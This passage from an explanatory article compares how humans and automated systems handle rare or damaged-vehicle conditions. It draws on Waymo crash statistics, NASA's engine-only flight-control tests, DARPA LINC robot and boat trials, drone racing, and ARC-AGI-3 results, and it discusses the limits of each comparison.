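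The main difficulty was making the records comparable. Robotaxi companies must report many minor incidents that a human driver would never mention, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They excluded most incidents this way, and different judgements would change the result somewhat. But drivers fail to report about half of all crashes, so the true human rate is higher than the rate in police records.

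Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo also found substantially fewer injury crashes in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). This is useful support, but the two studies are not independent, because they cover many of the same miles and both rely on Waymo's mileage figures. Neither covers enough miles to compare deaths reliably, since American drivers average a little more than one death per 100 million miles. By August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) put the company's total above 200 million, so later studies could be more precise.

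Waymo can suspend its service before a storm, so its record also leaves out some of the hardest miles. Because such storms are rare, this probably has little effect on the average, but those miles would have tested the cars in unusual conditions.

### A better average with worse rare events

A machine can crash less often than people overall and still do much worse than they do in rare conditions. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves some unusual condition, with these invented crash rates per million miles:

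| | Ordinary miles | Unusual miles | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4.0 | 40 | 4.00 |
| Machine | 1.3 | 400 | 1.34 |

In the unusual condition, the machine is ten times as dangerous as people, but its overall crash rate is about two thirds lower than theirs. Its overall rate would match theirs only if it crashed about once every 37 miles in that condition. An excellent overall crash rate is therefore good evidence of how safely a machine handles ordinary driving, but very weak evidence of how safely it handles unfamiliar situations.

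The robotaxi incidents also don't show that people would have done better. Nobody has counted how many human drivers stalled in the same floods or how many blocked junctions during the power cut, and people tend to film a stranded robotaxi more readily than a stranded family car.

Crash statistics also miss much of the harm in these events. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance by 40 minutes doesn't raise the crash rate unless there is a collision. Averages also don't show timing. 800 cars stalling on one evening could block a city's emergency routes, though the city would hardly notice if each stalled on a different day. San Francisco has therefore asked the state regulator to make the number, duration and location of such stops public. Waymo voluntarily released its figures for the day of the power cut, but still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its regular reports.

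## Humans and machines tested on the same task

Robotaxi crash rates mostly compare people with machines in ordinary conditions. A few research teams have instead damaged or disturbed a vehicle to measure how well a person and a computer could each control it. The oldest of these comparisons concerns the failure that the crew of United 232 faced, which left them only the engines to steer with.

### Landing on engine thrust

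NASA began this work in 1989, after aircraft had lost their main flight controls in about ten incidents over 20 years, killing some 1,200 people (NASA, 2001). Pilots had already discovered that they could steer with thrust, and NASA's Propulsion Controlled Aircraft (PCA) software automated the technique. Tests of PCA are therefore evidence of how well a machine can control a crippled aircraft once people have understood the failure, but not of whether a machine would have found the technique without them.

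With PCA, the pilot enters a flight path instead of moving the throttles. If the aircraft is descending too steeply, the computer raises the thrust of both engines. It also measures how fast the nose is rising or falling and adjusts the thrust before the aircraft overshoots, which damps the phugoid (the slow rise and fall that United 232 experienced). To turn, the computer runs one engine harder than the other. The control law is fixed and does not adapt in flight.

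Eight pilots flew an F-15 fighter with the propulsion-controlled aircraft (PCA) system, and each also tried an approach moving the throttles by hand. *Flight Testing a Propulsion-Controlled Aircraft Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and Maine, 1994) compares a PCA approach and a manual approach that the same pilot flew 15 minutes apart. Before the PCA approach, the pilot rolled the aircraft almost onto its side in a dive. The software levelled the wings and damped the pitching, and 11 minutes later the F-15 was 10 feet above the runway and on the centreline. On the manual approach, the aircraft was 200 to 1,000 feet to the right of the centreline, and its flight path swung by at least 3 degrees either way.

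At the approach speed of 150 knots, or about 253 feet per second, a path 3 degrees too steep adds about 13 feet per second to the rate of descent. The F-15's landing gear could withstand only 10 feet per second.

The guest pilots had little practice at manual approaches, like a crew in a real emergency. But the project's main pilot made many attempts and still put the chance of a safe landing at zero. Pilots had found such landings difficult but possible with practice in a simulator, so success in a simulator is weak evidence that a crew could land this way in a real aircraft.

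PCA landed the F-15 in April 1993, Kolano reports for Flightglobal. About 20 feet above the runway, the change in airflow near the ground pushed the nose down, and the added thrust did not stop it. The aircraft touched down firmly, at about 8 feet per second, on both landings that Burcham and colleagues describe. Because the margin was so small, the guest pilots always switched PCA off before touchdown.

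NASA and McDonnell Douglas then tested PCA on an MD-11, a three-engined airliner developed from the DC-10. Vintage Aviation News' *Flight Test Files* dates an engines-only landing to 29 August 1995. Burcham, Maine and colleagues (1996), in *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System*, describe four landings:

| How the aircraft followed the runway | Sink rate at touchdown | Distance from centreline | Distance past start of runway |
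|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot dialled in the path; safety pilot helped once | 4.5 feet per second | 25 feet | 5,000 feet |
| Pilot dialled in the path | 4 feet per second | On the centreline | 3,000 feet |
| Computer followed a radio landing beam | 5 feet per second | 1 foot | 1,200 feet |
| Computer followed a radio landing beam | Less than 2 feet per second | On the centreline | Not given |

In one landing, the aircraft began to sink too fast 30 feet above the ground, and the safety pilot slowed the descent with a small elevator movement. The other three landings used only the engines. United 232 was descending at 27 feet per second when it hit the ground, but it had real damage and no such software.

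Pilots thought PCA controlled the descent very well but was slow to begin a turn. In turbulence they needed three or four approaches before they could line up consistently, because they had to judge how early to command each turn. With the radio beam, the computer avoided this problem by making small corrections immediately. The weather was nearly ideal for both of those landings, although simulations suggested the system could also land safely in moderate turbulence.

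The MD-11's hydraulics were still working during the landings. In a separate test at altitude, the team switched off all three hydraulic systems, and the ailerons drifted upwards. The simulator had predicted that this would make the aircraft speed up, but it slowed almost to its minimum speed for flight with the flaps up. The crew switched one hydraulic system back on, adjusted the tail for a higher speed, and tried again. PCA then controlled the aircraft well with all the hydraulics off. But the crew had corrected the unexpected slowdown by using hydraulic power, which would be unavailable in a real hydraulic failure.

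### Faults that the developers did not choose

DARPA's LINC programme, which funds software for events that designers did not predict, planned a stricter test, described in its call for proposals, *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021). A separate government team would choose the faults, and each developer would drive a small tracked robot by remote control. Developers would receive details of the course shortly before each practice event, but no dimensions or terrain details before the test at the end of each phase.

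For one of the planned faults, the testers could change the robot's load by remotely draining a water tank on top of it. The developers would not be able to see inside the tank. The practice scores would depend on how long the robot took and how often it tipped over or failed.

This is close to the secret test that NASA's adaptive F-15 never had, though it is not completely blind, because the call listed likely kinds of fault, such as uneven loads, loose footing and lost sensors.

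The published results of the robot tests are much less detailed than the plan. DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) reports that the algorithms worked as intended at Sandia National Laboratories, but gives no scores. It does describe a robot whose treads had been damaged by high winds. The robot positioned its body like a sail, so the wind helped push it up a slope.

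That response is striking because most controllers try to cancel a disturbance rather than use it. But we can't tell from a single story how often a robot tried an odd posture that failed. In the same article, the programme's manager, John-Francis Mergen, says people are very good at working out how to keep going when something unforeseen happens, and that machines are not.

### Keeping two boats in position

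The programme's boat trials compared a person with a machine. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, developed the FALCON system with two laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In late 2025 Aurora tested FALCON on an uncrewed 1.5-metre boat that had to hold its position beside a 5-metre boat, as ships do when they transfer supplies at sea.

The trials included three types of hazard: wind, a failed thruster, and a simulated Venturi effect, in which water speeds up between two hulls and the lower pressure draws them together.

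| Control | What the human operator did | Time in the safe zone |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Steered the boat | 63% |
| AI-assisted | Steered while the software compensated for hazards | 82% |
| AI-guided | Set the speed and position while the software steered | 94% |

At these rates, the boat would spend 3.7 minutes of a ten-minute run outside the safe zone under manual control, 1.8 with assistance and 0.6 with guidance. After a hazard, it also took 61% less time on average to return to safe operation with guidance than under manual control.

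These are the developer's own figures, and Aurora does not say how many operators took part or how many runs they made. If one person did all the steering, the results might reflect that person's skill. If the manual runs came first, practice might also have improved the later scores.

The operator was not on board, so they also could not feel the boat's motion. The ground pilot in NASA's Learn-to-Fly tests had the same disadvantage. The large gap between 63% and 94% still suggests that the software helped, but it is not a reliable estimate of the software's advantage over an experienced helmsman on a ship.

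### FLAIR and the operator's commands

Researchers at Imperial College London also took part in LINC with FLAIR, a system that changes the operator's commands before they reach the vehicle's ordinary controller.

Suppose a robot's two tracks are 0.4 metres apart, and damage halves the speed of the left one. The operator asks for 0.6 metres per second straight ahead. The controller sets both tracks to 0.6, but the left one reaches only 0.3. The robot slows to 0.45 metres per second and turns left at about 43 degrees a second.

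FLAIR would instead send the controller a command for 0.9 metres per second and a right turn of 1.5 radians per second. The controller would command the left track to run at 1.2 metres per second and the right one at 0.6. Since the left track achieves only half of its commanded speed, both would run at 0.6, and the robot would go straight at the speed originally requested.

To find such a command, FLAIR records earlier commands and the movements that followed. It fits a formula for how much speed each track has lost, and this loss can vary with a measurement such as the robot's heading. It then adds corrections for particular commands, for example if the tracks slip only in sharp turns. These corrections come from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that makes predictions from similar examples and estimates their uncertainty. FLAIR uses the formula and corrections together to predict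 the results of 10,201 possible commands, and chooses the command whose predicted result is closest to what the operator requested.

If the model's predictions differ too much from the sensor readings, FLAIR discards its data and starts learning again. It also temporarily ignores isolated odd readings but keeps them, because they may be the first signs of a new fault.

An update takes up to about 225 milliseconds on the robot's own computer. Recovery takes longer, usually a few seconds, because the robot has to move before FLAIR has data to learn from.

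Allard, Flageat and colleagues (2026) report 740 experiments, lasting about 19 hours in total, in *Getting robots back on track by reconstituting control in unexpected situations* (*Nature Communications*). They used an automatic driver so that differences in human skill and fatigue would not affect the results. They compared their method with the linear-quadratic regulator and L1 adaptive control. The figures below show how much each fault increased the error between the driver's commands and the robot's movements, compared with an undisturbed robot.

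| Test | No help | FLAIR | Linear-quadratic regulator | L1 adaptive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winding course, constant fault | 39.6% | 7.5% | 14.2% | 7.4% |
| Winding course, changing fault | 39.3% | 17.1% | 24.6% | 30.3% |
| Slippery ramp | 29.8% | −0.3% | 15.1% | 22.4% |
| Simulated wind | 40.8% | 10.3% | 20.6% | 33.8% |
| Ramp with obstacles | 36.8% | 16.6% | 23.1% | 25.6% |

FLAIR removed between 55% and 101% of the extra error, with a median of 74%. Ntumba writes in Imperial's account of the work, *New AI method helps human operators regain control of vehicles*, that vehicles recovered "up to" 74% of normal operability, but 74% was the median, not the maximum. L1 adaptive control did equally well on the winding course when the fault stayed constant. FLAIR did clearly better when the fault changed or varied with the robot's heading.

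The researchers also tried online deep reinforcement learning, which had to learn on the moving robot. It behaved so unsafely on flat ground that they stopped it before it finished and did not try it on the other circuits. Ntumba attributes the failure largely to the small amount of data available during live operation. FLAIR probably needs less data because it already contains the equations of a tracked vehicle, so it can infer a lot from a few movements about commands it has not tried.

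FLAIR's built-in equations also make the test easier than an unanticipated fault would be. The researchers simulated damage and wind by slowing one track, the type of fault that FLAIR's formula describes. An engineer chose in advance which measurement the fault might depend on. The slippery ramp and the obstacles added real disturbances, but Allard and colleagues leave to later work sideways forces that do not act through the tracks. FLAIR fails if the sensors stop working, and it cannot overcome a force stronger than the motors.

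FLAIR can show the operator how a disturbance varies, for example by plotting how strongly a simulated canal bank pulls on the robot at each position. A person could use this information to choose a safer route, but the experiments used an automatic driver that could not, so they did not measure whether it improves human decisions.

### Racing drones

People and machines can compete with the same aircraft in drone racing. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) raced a drone called Swift against three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races. The pilots had a week to practise on the track, and Swift had trained for the same track in simulation.

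Swift was faster than the human pilots but less robust to change. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people can cope with different lighting and can continue after a crash if the drone still works. Swift's vision system relied on the track looking as it had in training, and Swift had no training in recovering from a crash.

In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi. The organisers provided the drone hardware and designed the track, so the win was better evidence that a machine can race outside its developers' laboratory. But the race did not include damage or unexpected weather.

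Drones can also learn to fly faster after a change. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) describes a drone that increased its maximum speed from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second after about 100 seconds of learning in flight. The learning ran on a workstation on the ground. The researchers also tested the method with extra weight, a damaged propeller and both together. No human pilot flew the damaged drone for comparison.

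### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well people and AI models handle the unfamiliar by placing them in small interactive games without instructions. The player must discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, but when the test appeared in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports September results for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between models, while the higher score shows what Astra can do with software suited to it.

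These are strong results for learning rules and finding a goal, but weak evidence about flying, because the games are turn-based. An unstable aircraft could go out of control while the pilot was still thinking. A player can also try an unhelpful move to see what happens, but a pilot near the ground may have no room to experiment.

### Comparing the trials

The trials differ in more than the machines they used:

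| Trial | Who chose the novelty | Who set the goal | Time available | Human practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 on engines alone | NASA, based on known accidents | Pilot | Several minutes | Many attempts for the main pilot, very few for guests | Software landed; manual approaches failed |
| MD-11 on engines alone | NASA and McDonnell Douglas | Pilot | Several minutes | Simulator and flight practice | Four software landings, one with elevator help; no matched manual landings |
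| FALCON boats | Not stated | Operator | Continuous control | Not stated | 63% in the safe zone manually, 94% with guidance |
| FLAIR | Researchers | Researchers, through a marked course | Continuous control | No human operator | Removed a median of 74% of the extra error |
| Swift | No new condition introduced | Race rules | Fractions of a second per decision | One week on the track | Software won 15 of 25 races |
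| ARC-AGI-3 | Puzzle designers | Player had to discover it | Game waits for each move | None on the test games | People can solve every game; Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% |

They also measured different parts of the task:

| Trial | Noticing | Staying in control | Learning | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 and MD-11 | No | Yes | No | No |
| FALCON boats | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| FLAIR | Machine only | Machine only | Machine only | No |
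| Swift | No | Yes | No | Racing tactics only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The boats' recovery time probably included noticing the hazard and learning to compensate, but Aurora did not measure the two separately. In all the vehicle trials, a person, a course or a set of race rules supplied the goal. None tested whether a machine would abandon its original destination, as the crew of Qantas flight 32 did.

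The amount of preparation also differed. Engineers spent three years developing the MD-11 software, and after early flights they changed its settings to make the aircraft turn faster. The guest pilots on the F-15 had a briefing and some simulator sessions. The software's longer preparation is a realistic advantage when the failure is known, because engineers can install the same software on many aircraft, whereas every crew has to practise for itself. For an unanticipated failure, a fair comparison would give the software's developers no more warning than the crew gets.
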